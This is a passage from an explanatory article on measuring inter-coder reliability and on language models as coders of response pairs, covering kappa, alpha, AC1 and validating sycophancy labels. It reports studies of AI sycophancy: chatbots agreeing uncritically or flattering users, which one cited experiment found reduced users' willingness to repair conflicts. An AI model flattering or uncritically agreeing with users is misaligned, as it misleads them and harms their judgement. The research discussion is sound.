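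Other writers set different thresholds. Neuendorf's *The Content Analysis Guidebook* (2002), which Lombard and colleagues quote, reviews several rules of thumb and finds that everyone would accept 0.90 and most people would accept 0.80, with little consensus below that. On a scale common in medicine, the statisticians Landis and Koch label agreement from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that their categories were arbitrary. A coefficient of 0.65 therefore counts as substantial agreement on their scale, even though it is too low for even tentative conclusions under another convention.

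Lombard and colleagues used a more lenient rule in their own survey. They accepted a variable if alpha reached 0.70 or, if it didn't, if percent agreement reached 90%. For example, the variable for whether an article reported the amount of coder training, which 9% did, had an alpha of 0.66 but passed because the coders agreed on 94% of articles. The 90% rule is risky for rare attributes. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of units belong to one category and 5% to another. Coders who labelled at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time and pass. Krippendorff replied to Lombard and colleagues in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004), arguing that misconceptions about these coefficients were widespread in the field.

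A single value can also look more precise than it is. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating alpha on thousands of random resamples of the data. For the newspaper study, the 95% interval around 0.76 ran from 0.71 to 0.81. The true value had about a 1% chance of being below 0.70 but a 95% chance of being below 0.80. The flattery example is far less certain because it contains so few yeses. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.04 to 0.62.

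That interval excludes zero, so the coders did better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff call this test irrelevant because trustworthy data should be close to perfect agreement, which is a much higher standard than beating chance. The fidelity filter in WIMHF has the same weakness.

Even a high coefficient can mislead if the disagreements follow a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items whose correct labels they knew, then added varying amounts of coding error. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the flawed labels and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network learned the true pattern even from very unreliable labels. But when the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so it looked more accurate against the flawed labels than it was. If the true pattern was weak, this could happen with a kappa above 0.80.

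Researchers should therefore examine the disagreements as well as count them. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures of the two kinds of error to accompany alpha. In the flattery example, researchers could start by checking whether one coder says yes more often and whether the 12 disputed pairs have something in common, such as a large difference in length.

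### The dispute over rare attributes

Many researchers find it odd that 88% agreement can produce a coefficient of 0.33. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it affects alpha just as much. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a more extreme case. Two raters check 125 people for a trait. Both find it in 118 and they disagree about the other seven, so they agree 94.4% of the time. Scott's pi, which is nearly identical to alpha for two coders, is −0.03. Gwet considers this plainly wrong and proposes another coefficient, AC1.

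Gwet's reasoning is that agreement can be due to chance only when at least one rater guesses. A rater who isn't guessing is assumed to give the correct label, and a guess is a coin toss, so a guess produces agreement half the time. The remaining problem is to estimate how often raters guess. Guessing would push the labels towards an even split, so Gwet takes a lopsided split as a sign that there was little of it. If p is the average share of yes labels, the estimated share of units that involve a guess is 4p(1 − p), and half of those produce chance agreement:

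AC1 = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ), where Aₑ = 2p(1 − p)

For the flattery labels, p is 0.1. That implies that the coders guess on 36% of pairs and agree by chance on 18%, so AC1 = (0.88 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.85. By this measure, the labels for the same 100 pairs look highly reliable. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers have proposed AC1 for testing model coders when the categories are very uneven.

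Vach and Gerke (2023) examined whether AC1 can replace kappa. AC1's formula gives reason to doubt that it can, because 2p(1 − p) is also the probability that two coders labeling at random will disagree. The table compares the flattery example with two others. In the second row, the labels match exactly as often as chance predicts. Lombard and colleagues use the same counts, with yes and no reversed, to illustrate a kappa of zero. In the third row, half of the pairs differ on the attribute.

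| 100 pairs | Both yes | Split | Both no | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery example | 4 | 12 | 84 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Random labelling, rare attribute | 1 | 18 | 81 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Common attribute | 44 | 12 | 44 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Coders whose labels are unrelated to the texts can thus get an AC1 of 0.78. Gwet could answer that real coders don't label this way, and that a coder who says no to 90% of pairs usually has good reason to. That may well be true of a trained clinician making a clear diagnosis. It is harder to assume for coders judging flattery, because two careful coders may both be confident and still disagree, which cannot happen in Gwet's model.

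Artstein and Poesio accept that coders can have a low coefficient even when most of their labels are correct, but argue that the low value is justified, because anyone can be right most of the time about a rare attribute by always saying no. Analysts need to test whether the coders recognise the rare cases. When the attribute is rare and the coders say yes equally often, kappa is a little below the share of one coder's yeses that the other confirms. In the flattery example, that share is 4 out of 10. Gwet's raters never agreed that the trait was absent, so their labels provide no evidence that they can recognise its absence.

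This argument seems stronger for the study of preferences. In a regression like the one in the cactus example, a label of 0 adds nothing to the sum, so all the evidence about flattery comes from the pairs labeled yes. If two coders mostly label different pairs yes, the attribute weight will depend on who did the coding. AC1 can still be informative alongside alpha and the full table of counts, but it needs its own standards. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that Landis and Koch's scale does not suit AC1.

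None of these formulas makes up for a shortage of examples. If flattery differs in 10% of pairs, each coder will answer yes for about 30 pairs in a random sample of 300. If an attribute differs in only 2% of pairs, each coder will answer yes for about 6.

### When the coder is a model

The routine needs some changes when one of the coders is a language model. A model cannot attend a training session, so the prompt has to contain all its instructions. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with three doctoral students on 100 random texts from each of 14 political science studies. The students used the same codebooks as the models and did not discuss difficult cases, because a discussion could have given them rules that the models never received. Researchers who want their coders to discuss cases can hold the discussion first, add the results to the codebook and then test humans and models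 on new pairs. Pairs used to refine the prompt or select the model are part of training and should not count towards the final figure.

Running the same model twice is not a substitute for a second coder. Krippendorff calls a coder's ability to repeat their own labels stability, and considers it weaker evidence than agreement between independent coders. Many models have a temperature setting that controls how random their output is. At a low temperature, a model may repeat nearly every label even if the codebook is so vague that no two people would read it alike.

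Some researchers run a model several times and keep the most frequent label, which Marston and colleagues describe as an effective way to reduce random variation. This method cannot remove a consistent error and can make it more frequent. If a model mislabels a pair in 80% of its runs, the majority of five independent runs will be wrong about 94% of the time.

A second model is a better check only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first model's. Content analysts avoid using close acquaintances as coders, and two models from the same developer raise a similar concern. Models from different developers may also have learned from much of the same text and through similar training methods. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that models tend to prefer longer and more detailed options, probably because training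 on human preferences often rewards length. Two models that both treat the longer response as more helpful will agree for a reason unrelated to the codebook. A reliability test therefore also needs at least two human coders, with separate coefficients for agreement among the humans and between the humans and the model.

Response order can produce false agreement in the same way. Xu and colleagues also describe a position bias, in which models favour options that come earlier. Two models with this bias that receive the responses in the same order will tend to choose the first one when uncertain, and their matching labels will raise alpha. To correct for this, researchers can label each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time. A model that bases its label on the text should then change its answer from "first" to "second". If it answers "first" both times, the label reflects position,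 and the researcher should count that pair as inconsistent. Recording it as "neither" would mix pairs that are equal on the attribute with pairs that the model labelled inconsistently.

The "neither" label has to stay in both the prompt and the calculation. Without it in the prompt, a coder who sees no difference in flattery has to invent one. Dropping the "neither" pairs from the calculation is just as bad. In the flattery example, a researcher who kept only the pairs on which both coders said yes would have four left. If the coders agreed on which response was more flattering in all four, the researcher could report 100% agreement and leave out the 12 pairs on which they disagreed about whether there was any difference.

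Lombard and colleagues ask researchers to report how they drew the reliability sample, how many coders took part, how long training lasted and where readers can find the codebook. For a model, the equivalent information includes its exact version, the full prompt, the temperature and any reasoning settings, the dates and number of runs, and the treatment of response order and inconsistent answers. Studies that compare a model with human coders should describe the human coding just as carefully. Marston and colleagues point out that several such evaluations do not report how the human coders were trained, how they resolved disagreements or how well they agreed with one another, so readers cannot judge how much a model's agreement with them means.

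Small changes to the wording of a prompt can alter a study's findings. Xu and colleagues cite a replication of 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, in which trying a few paraphrases of the prompt was enough to make any result statistically significant. Researchers should therefore also report the prompts they rejected, and preferably choose the final one before they look at how the labels relate to people's choices.

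## How closely models agree with human coders and with one another

Most of the evidence on models as coders comes from ordinary texts, such as speeches, news reports and social media posts. In an early study, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT label the relevance, topic, stance and framing of texts. According to Haman's summary in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), ChatGPT did better than crowd workers at about a thirtieth of the cost.

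"Better" here meant matching other human coders' labels more often. Most later studies kept this design, and Nakamura and colleagues explain its weakness. It scores a disagreement between a model and a human the same way whether the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the codebook allows both answers.

### Fourteen political science studies

Nakamura and colleagues compared coders with one another rather than with an answer key. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. The 13 models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The researchers themselves, three doctoral students, coded the same texts. They skipped the training and pilot coding that Lombard and colleagues recommend, and they worked from codebooks they had reconstructed from the published articles. A trained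 team would probably have agreed more often.

| Concept | Alpha among the three students | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Finance | 0.64 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| Western dysfunction | 0.39 | 89% |
| Fund allocation | 0.38 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
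| Art of rulership | 0.36 | 75% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Only one of the 14 concepts, negative campaigning, reached an alpha of 0.80, and 11 fell below 0.667, the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. Some alphas are low because the category is rare. On commercial issues, for instance, the students agreed 90% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.37. Rarity doesn't explain the low alpha for emotive rhetoric, where the students agreed 53% of the time, about what three people would get by tossing coins.

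The models agreed with the students about as much as the students agreed with one another. For the seven concepts at the top of the table, alpha among the students averaged 0.61, and alpha between each model and the students averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except Mistral 7B. For the seven concepts at the bottom, the average was 0.28 among the students and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the same models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders.

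The equivalence is real, but it applies only to these students, and a model that matches human coders at 0.28 is no more usable than they are. Models also agreed with the students more than the students agreed with one another, which can happen when people make scattered mistakes. Suppose half of the texts belong to a category and each person labels 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. Two people would then agree on 68% of texts (0.8² + 0.2²), for an alpha of about 0.36. A perfect coder would agree with each of them on 80%, for an alpha of about 0.60. A model that was right only 80% of the time, also with independent errors, would match the human figure exactly, so matching untrained coders is a fairly low standard.

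### Trouble with the same texts

The models disagreed with a student more often on texts where the other two students disagreed with each other. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one student at a time and checked whether the other two agreed on a text. For the top seven concepts, the models matched the student set aside on 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% of texts where they did not. For the bottom seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

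The models also disagreed with one another more often on texts that divided the students. For the top seven concepts, two models picked at random gave different labels to about 8% of the texts on which the students were unanimous and to roughly a quarter of the texts on which the students disagreed. For two of the studies, five political scientists who work on the topics coded the ten texts that had divided the models least and the ten that had divided them most. The political scientists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second.

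Nakamura and colleagues see this as evidence that the texts or the coding rules are ambiguous, and tested the idea by rewriting one codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. On the question about an adversary's domestic politics, alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between the students and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. The students had an advantage, since they wrote the new rules and had already coded the same texts. Most of the recent models improved too without this advantage, so the clearer rules probably account for much of the gain. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

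Researchers could use disagreement among models to find the texts that people should review, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend, but this would miss some of them. On the texts that split the students, about three quarters of model pairs still gave the same label. When three people split two to one, only one pair in three agrees. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because these texts were selected for the students' disagreement. Even so, agreement among all the models is weak evidence that a text is clear to people.

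Some texts will remain ambiguous under any codebook, and for these Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 20 of 100 response pairs clearly differ in flattery and another 15 are ambiguous, the share that differs is between 20% and 35%. To avoid reading every text, researchers can estimate the ambiguous share from disagreement among models, then correct the estimate with a random sample that people have checked.

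Xu and colleagues try to divide a model's errors into those that come from the task and those that come from the model. After one group has settled the reference labels, two other people code a sample using the model's instructions, and their error rate stands in for the difficulty of the task. The method treats near misses separately from larger errors, which suits attribute labels. For each kind of error, the calculation is:

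task share of the model's errors = human error rate / (human error rate + model error rate)

If people make a certain kind of error on 10% of items and the model makes it on 20%, the formula attributes a third of the model's errors to the task. When the two rates are equal, it still attributes half of the model's errors to the model, even though people did no better. It also uses only the rates, so it doesn't show whether the model and the people went wrong on the same items. The text-by-text comparison in the political science study is more informative on this point.

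Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom coded 20 texts from one study. The workers disagreed more on the texts that had divided the models or the students, but they consistently agreed with the students less than the models did. This supports the early result of Gilardi and colleagues without treating anyone's labels as the truth.

### Higher scores on benchmarks

Agreement was much higher on ContentBench, the benchmark that Haman introduced. A coder sorts its 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research into genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. The ten best of 59 models matched the reference labels on 97% to nearly 100% of the posts, at a cost of about one to five dollars per 50,000 posts.

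The reference labels, however, came from models. Haman kept a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and then checked the labels by hand. The benchmark therefore measures how often cheaper models agree with stronger ones on posts that the stronger ones all labeled the same way. Scores near 100% are compatible with the much lower alphas in political science. In the comparison with specialists, the students and the models gave the same label 96% of the time on the texts where the models disagreed least.

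A high overall score can also hide a weak category. In the balanced half of ContentBench, the 59 models recognised an average of 52% of the sarcastic posts, compared with at least 93% of the posts in every other category. One sarcastic post praised a gain of 0.8 points on a 100-point test as "exactly the kind of robust, scalable impact we need". Only 11 models recognised the sarcasm, and the rest labelled it genuine praise. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, got 76% of the balanced posts right but only 4% of a harder set made up entirely of sarcastic ones. Flattery may be similarly hard to code, because a coder has to notice the praise and also decide whether it is deserved.

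To create reference labels, Marston and colleagues had two experienced coders read 150 transcripts in which a fictional refugee describes unmet needs, and assign each transcript a main need from nine categories. The coders reached an alpha of 0.94, and a lead researcher settled their few disagreements. The researchers then tested 46 configurations of 20 models with the same codebook. Of these, 32 reached an alpha of at least 0.80 with the reference labels. The best, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.92, and the lowest was 0.17.

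A model's reliability can depend on whether it reasons before answering. With reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.61 to 0.82, and one of Google's Gemma 4 models rose from 0.66 to 0.90.

GPT-5.4 chose the same main need as the human coders 90.7% of the time. In another 9.1% of cases it chose a different need that the coders had also rated as important, and it almost never chose one that was absent. The better models usually identified the needs a refugee had mentioned, and erred mainly in judging which mattered most.

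Conditions were favourable, though, because each transcript had an intended answer, which real interviews lack. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the transcripts from outlines that specified the main need. The study comes from the makers of KoboToolbox, a data collection platform that offers AI-assisted coding. They acknowledge this interest and report results for all 46 configurations.

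### Codebooks with unusual definitions

Models also make errors that shared ambiguity does not explain. Haman cites a 2026 study by Goodall and colleagues of ethnographic texts, in which models were far from accurate enough even on features that human coders labelled with strong agreement. If people can apply a rule consistently and a model cannot, the rule is probably not at fault. Marston and colleagues describe one cause of such errors, where a model picks a code because of a prominent word even though the passage is about something else.

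Models seem to have particular difficulty with codebooks that give a concept a special meaning. Nakamura and colleagues cite Halterman and Keith (2026), who found that models can struggle to follow political science codebooks for complex, researcher-defined concepts. A codebook for response pairs might, for example, count agreement with a user as sycophancy only if the user is wrong. A model that uses the everyday meaning of the word instead would also code agreement with a correct user as sycophancy.

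Stronger models appear to do better. Nakamura and colleagues repeated their comparison with Halterman and Keith's adaptation of a detailed codebook, which has 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three students averaged 0.46. On two other tasks with published coding instructions, the best models agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders had agreed with one another. The Pakistan result is encouraging but may be somewhat inflated, because Haman warns that training data may already include public datasets, and this one has been in use for over a decade.

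### A test for replacing a human coder

These averages don't tell a researcher whether a particular model can take over a particular coding job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure for deciding this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three human coders, who label the same sample as the model. It then works as follows:

1. Set one human coder aside. Call her Ana.
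2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining human coders who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as Ana.
3. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as Ana's, and give Ana a point if hers is at least as high as the model's. If they tie, both get a point.
4. Average the points over all items. This gives a score for the model, ρ(model), and one for Ana, ρ(Ana).
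5. Test whether ρ(model) > ρ(Ana) − ε. The allowance ε favours the model because it is cheaper and faster than a person. The suggested value is 0.2 if the human coders are experts and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
6. Repeat the comparison with each of the other coders set aside, and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

The result can depend on ε, the allowance. Suppose that in a sample of 100 response pairs, the model and Ana tie on 70, the model is closer to the other coders on 12, and Ana is closer on 18. The model scores 0.82 and Ana 0.88, a gap of 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.05. If ε is 0.2, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors below the allowance, so the model wins. If ε is 0.1, the gap is only about 0.7 standard errors below it, which is not significant, so the model loses.

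The test is useful because it compares a model with how well people actually do, but this also means a model can pass on an attribute that people code unreliably. On a question like the one about emotive rhetoric, where the students agreed no more than chance would predict, a model that guessed would do about as well as any of them and would pass, given enough texts. Researchers therefore need an acceptable alpha among the human coders before they can put much weight on a pass.

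### Agreement on response pairs

Coding a pair of responses is harder than coding a single text, because the coder has to compare the two, ignore their order and recognise when they don't differ. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, gave this task to 21 models, using 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources, including HH-RLHF. They asked each model which response was better and, in separate prompts, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity, warmth and sycophancy. The models answered every attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, for a total of 182.7 million answers.

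Two of the smallest models chose whichever response came second about 80% of the time, so the main comparison leaves them out. Pairs of the other 19 models agreed on 91.9% of attribute labels when they preferred the same response and on 85.9% when they preferred different ones. Cao and colleagues call this a "hidden consensus", meaning that models often identify the same differences between two responses but weight them differently.

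These percentages cover only cases in which both models gave a definite answer and kept it when the order of the responses changed. For models that preferred different responses, these cases made up 22% of all combinations of a response pair and an attribute. The models therefore agreed in about 19% of combinations (0.859 × 0.22) and disagreed in about 3%. In the remaining 78%, at least one model gave no definite answer or changed its answer with the order. Giving no definite answer may often be correct, since most pairs don't differ in humour, for instance.

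The consensus looks much weaker without this filter. On the same pairs, models agreed on 90.7% of filtered attribute labels and 77.1% of overall choices. When Cao and colleagues used only the first answer to each attribute question, attribute agreement fell to 76.5%, about the same as agreement on the better response (76.7%). When they counted "no definite answer" as a third label, kappa was 0.43 for the filtered attribute labels and 0.49 for the overall choices, so by this measure the models agreed slightly less about attributes than about which response was better. Much of the disagreement about attributes was over whether the responses differed on them at all.

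The models chose the better response only once, in one order, so the filter removed unstable attribute labels but could not remove unstable choices. Cao and colleagues report all these checks and limit their conclusion to the labels that pass the filter.

Agreement also varies widely between attributes, which the averages do not show. The table uses all 21 models, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 91.9% and 85.9% above. The last column shows the share of pairs for which both models gave a usable label.

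| Attribute | Agreement, same preferred response | Agreement, different preferred responses | Both labels usable, different preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 88.8% | 89.2% | 13.6% |
| Politeness | 89.0% | 85.3% | 12.0% |
| Sycophancy | 83.1% | 84.0% | 4.2% |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 70.1% | 26.7% |
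| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 14.8% |

These percentages are not corrected for chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the 64.2% agreement on factual accuracy corresponds to a kappa of about 0.28, and the 91.5% agreement on harmfulness to about 0.83. But the harmfulness figure covers only one pair in twenty. Models also agree fairly well on sycophancy, but only on the few pairs for which both can give a stable label, and a study of sycophancy would have to rely on those pairs.

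The low agreement on factual accuracy is the most worrying result, because researchers often want to know whether people prefer more accurate responses. In Feedback Forensics, Gemini matched the two human coders on factual correctness 64% of the time. A second study reported a nearly identical figure, which is probably a coincidence, but both studies found this label much less dependable than most. Models also agree well on hallucination rate but poorly on factual accuracy, which is strange because a response that invents more facts should usually be less accurate.

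Models tend to agree less on labels for the attributes that most influence their choices. Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each model's own choices and ranked the attributes by the size of their weights. When models preferred different responses, they agreed on 76.8% of labels for the quarter of attributes with the largest weights, and on 87.1% for the quarter with the smallest. There are exceptions, including harmfulness, which has the largest weight of all.

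Researchers also can't freely swap one model's labels for another's. Regressions that used a model's own labels predicted 82.2% of its choices. When Cao and colleagues kept the weights but substituted another model's labels, accuracy fell to 73.9%. When they gave every model the same labels, based on the majority of the 19 models, and estimated the weights again, accuracy was 82.0%. Different labels can therefore predict about equally well, but the weights have to be estimated again whenever the coder changes.

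### People and models on the same pairs

Agreement between models doesn't directly show whether they agree with people, so Cao and colleagues asked seven people to judge 23 pairs. In one pair, a user wants the best home workout routine. Response A says that the best routine depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer, while response B lists six exercises. All 21 models and all seven people judged B more specific. The models split almost evenly on which response was better, but six of the seven people preferred B.

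Across the 23 pairs, the people agreed with one another on 92.3% of attribute labels but only 62.1% of overall choices. The majority of the people and the majority of the models gave the same answer on 54 of 55 attribute questions, and the people tied on the other. On the overall choice, the people had a majority in 22 pairs, and the majority of the models agreed with it in 13 of them.

These are the study's most direct comparisons between humans and models, and the results look excellent, but the comparisons were easy. The researchers chose pairs with differences that readers could see, and asked about only two or three of the 87 attributes for each pair. The results don't show how often people and models would agree on a random pair, or on an attribute such as factual accuracy that requires outside knowledge. People also gave their overall preference before labelling the attributes, which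 may have influenced the labels.

Comparing majorities also hides disagreement among the people. In one pair, both responses gave advice on becoming a morning person. All 16 models that gave a stable answer on which was more insightful chose A. Four people chose A, two chose B and one chose neither. This counts as a match because both majorities chose A.

### Which findings carry over to response pairs

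Some lessons from ordinary texts seem to hold for pairs. In both settings, very small models are unreliable coders, and reliability depends heavily on what the coder has to judge. Clearer codebooks would probably help with pairs too, although Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

High scores for classifying single texts don't establish that models can compare responses reliably. An alpha of 0.92 for the main need in a refugee's transcript shows that a model can choose among nine well-defined categories when each text has an intended answer, but not that it can tell which of two responses is more flattering, or recognize that neither is. A coder comparing two responses may also prefer one of them. Agreement on factual accuracy fell by almost 23 points when models preferred different responses, while agreement on verbosity barely changed. One possible cause is a halo effect, in which an overall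 impression influences the labels for separate attributes.

It is also unclear how much shared ambiguity explains disagreement about pairs. Two political scientists may reasonably differ on whether a speech is emotive. But if one model rates response A as more accurate and another rates B as more accurate, often at least one of them is wrong, and checking the facts would show which.

Errors in single attributes can add up when an explanation uses several of them, as in the labelling system from *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model assigns six attributes to each prompt, such as its topic and whether it asks for a specific method, and four to each response, such as whether it is a refusal. Eight written rules then turn the attributes into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts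 decides which response is preferred. Anyone with the stored attributes can recompute the result exactly, but Lyu and Rahmani stress that this does not make the attributes correct.

A single wrong attribute can reverse a preference. Suppose a student asks a conceptual question about chemistry for a class. Under the rules, a substantive answer is helpful and a refusal is unjustified, so the answer is preferred. If the model mislabels the question as a request for a specific method, the same rules make the answer harmful and the refusal justified, so the refusal is preferred. A model that labelled each of the six prompt attributes correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right for only about 74% of prompts (0.95⁶).

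Missing labels can also be concentrated in one kind of prompt. The Llama model gave no usable answer for eight of the 200 prompts that people had also labelled, and all eight were harmful prompts about self-harm. A reliability test that dropped the missing labels would have left out some of the prompts where mistakes matter most.

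## Whether a label measures the attribute it names

Every coder, human or model, may label response A in the cactus pair as agreeing more with the user because they all reacted to its cheerful tone. Whether the label "agrees with the user" measures agreement is a question of construct validity. No single coefficient can answer it, so researchers need several kinds of evidence. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) lists six kinds. Four are especially useful for response pairs: whether the label covers the concept, matches other measures of it, can be separated from measures of different concepts, and relates to outside facts as expected.

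### The evidence for one attribute

A codebook has good coverage if it includes everything that belongs to the concept. A response can agree with the cactus owner by telling her she is right, by giving her a daily watering schedule without comment, or by leaving out the warning about rot. A coder who looks only for phrases like "you're right" will miss the last two. Sycophancy, the broader concept, is harder to cover. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured it as agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, or failing to question how they framed a request for advice. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call it a "fragmented construct". Two studies that report results on sycophancy can therefore have measured different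 things.

A researcher can check whether a model's labels agree with a second measure of the same attribute. This is usually human coding, but a rating scale would also work. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale developed with 877 people, who read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The final version has eight items covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. If a model's labels are valid, responses it labels as agreeing more with the user should also score higher on the agreement items. Such comparisons are uncommon. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, finds that researchers mostly measure sycophancy without direct human assessment, even though the concept is about winning human approval.

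The label also has to distinguish its attribute from related ones. Warmth and agreement, for example, can occur separately. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, adopting the user's position, from praise, a favourable evaluation of the position or the person. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adds that politeness, warmth, appropriate empathy and genuine agreement are not sycophantic by themselves. Distinct attributes can still be correlated. In two of Rehani and colleagues' studies, people who saw more uncritical agreement in a chatbot also tended to find it more empathetic, with a correlation of 0.34 in both.

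Their data also suggest that models separate uncritical agreement from excitement less well than people do. Some chatbots had instructions to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. On a five-point scale, people rated the flattering chatbots 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than the challenging ones on uncritical agreement, but only about 0.4 points higher on excitement. Three language models using the same scale rated them 2.2 to 2.6 points higher on agreement and 1.9 to 2.2 points higher on excitement. The excitement gap was a quarter to a third of the agreement gap for people, and more than four fifths of it for every model.

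The comparison is not exact because the models rated many more conversations than the people did, but this is the pattern one would expect from a halo effect. Rehani and colleagues conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do. That is true of telling flattering chatbots from challenging ones, but a coder of preference data has to tell agreement from enthusiasm, which is harder.

A valid label should predict the effects of the attribute it names. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found experimentally that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. If a coder's agreement labels are valid, conversations in which it labels more agreement should reduce that willingness more. This check doesn't depend on any coder's opinion, but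 a label that measured warmth or praise instead might also pass, since those could produce the same effect.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Sharma and colleagues used labels that did not distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. In an invented dataset, the user is right in 80% of the pairs, and people choose the more agreeing response in 60% of those. The user is wrong in the other 20%, and there people have no preference. Overall, they choose the more agreeing response 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50), so a regression with a single agreement label gives it a weight of about 0.32. A reader could easily conclude that people reward flattery. With separate labels for the same choices, agreement with a correct user gets a weight of 0.41 and agreement with a mistaken user gets zero.

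Bhattacharjee and colleagues built this distinction into the codebook for their model coder, which they call a grader. It works in three steps:

1. The grader finds each claim the user makes and gives it one of seven validity labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported by evidence, contested among experts, based on religion or values, or unverifiable.
2. It places the response on a seven-step agreeability scale, which runs from strong challenge (0) through neutral (3) to explicit validation (6).
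3. Fixed rules combine the two labels. They flag the response for inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correction.

Response A in the cactus pair would get a high agreeability score and a flag. If the owner had said that her cactus needs very little water, a response confirming this would get an equally high score but no flag.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. They split the four-way choices in Community Alignment into pairs, and had 63,710 pairs in total. The grader scored each response separately, and the researchers compared the two scores in each pair.

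### Checks on the grader

For the larger of two checks, three of the authors labelled 299 responses as containing inappropriate agreement or not, without seeing the grader's answers. They discussed their disagreements before settling their final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 of the 299 responses (91.97%), with a kappa of 0.84. It flagged all 131 responses that the majority considered inappropriate, but also 24 of the 168 that the majority considered acceptable, or about one in seven.

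In the other check, five people experienced in interpreting rules for AI behaviour agreed on labels for 99 cases that were not in the grader's prompt. The grader gave the same label in 92 cases (92.9%).

These results are good, and more than most studies of preference data offer, but they leave out some of what the main findings depend on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the published figures come from labels the human coders settled on after discussion, so nobody knows how well the coders would have agreed without it. Even after discussion, the three authors found inappropriate agreement in 46%, 37% and 43% of the responses.

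A bigger problem is that both checks report on the flag, while the main results use the agreeability scale. In the second check, many of the remaining errors were between neighbouring steps of the scale, such as implicit and explicit validation. These errors will rarely change the flag, but they can change which of two responses counts as more agreeable. The researchers also give no separate accuracy figure for the validity labels. To assign a validity label, the grader must judge whether the user is right. This is close to judging factual accuracy, which Cao and colleagues found models often disagree about.

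### How often people chose the more agreeable response

The table compares the chosen response with the rejected one. The gap is the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points. The last two columns give the gap when another model graded a smaller set of pairs.

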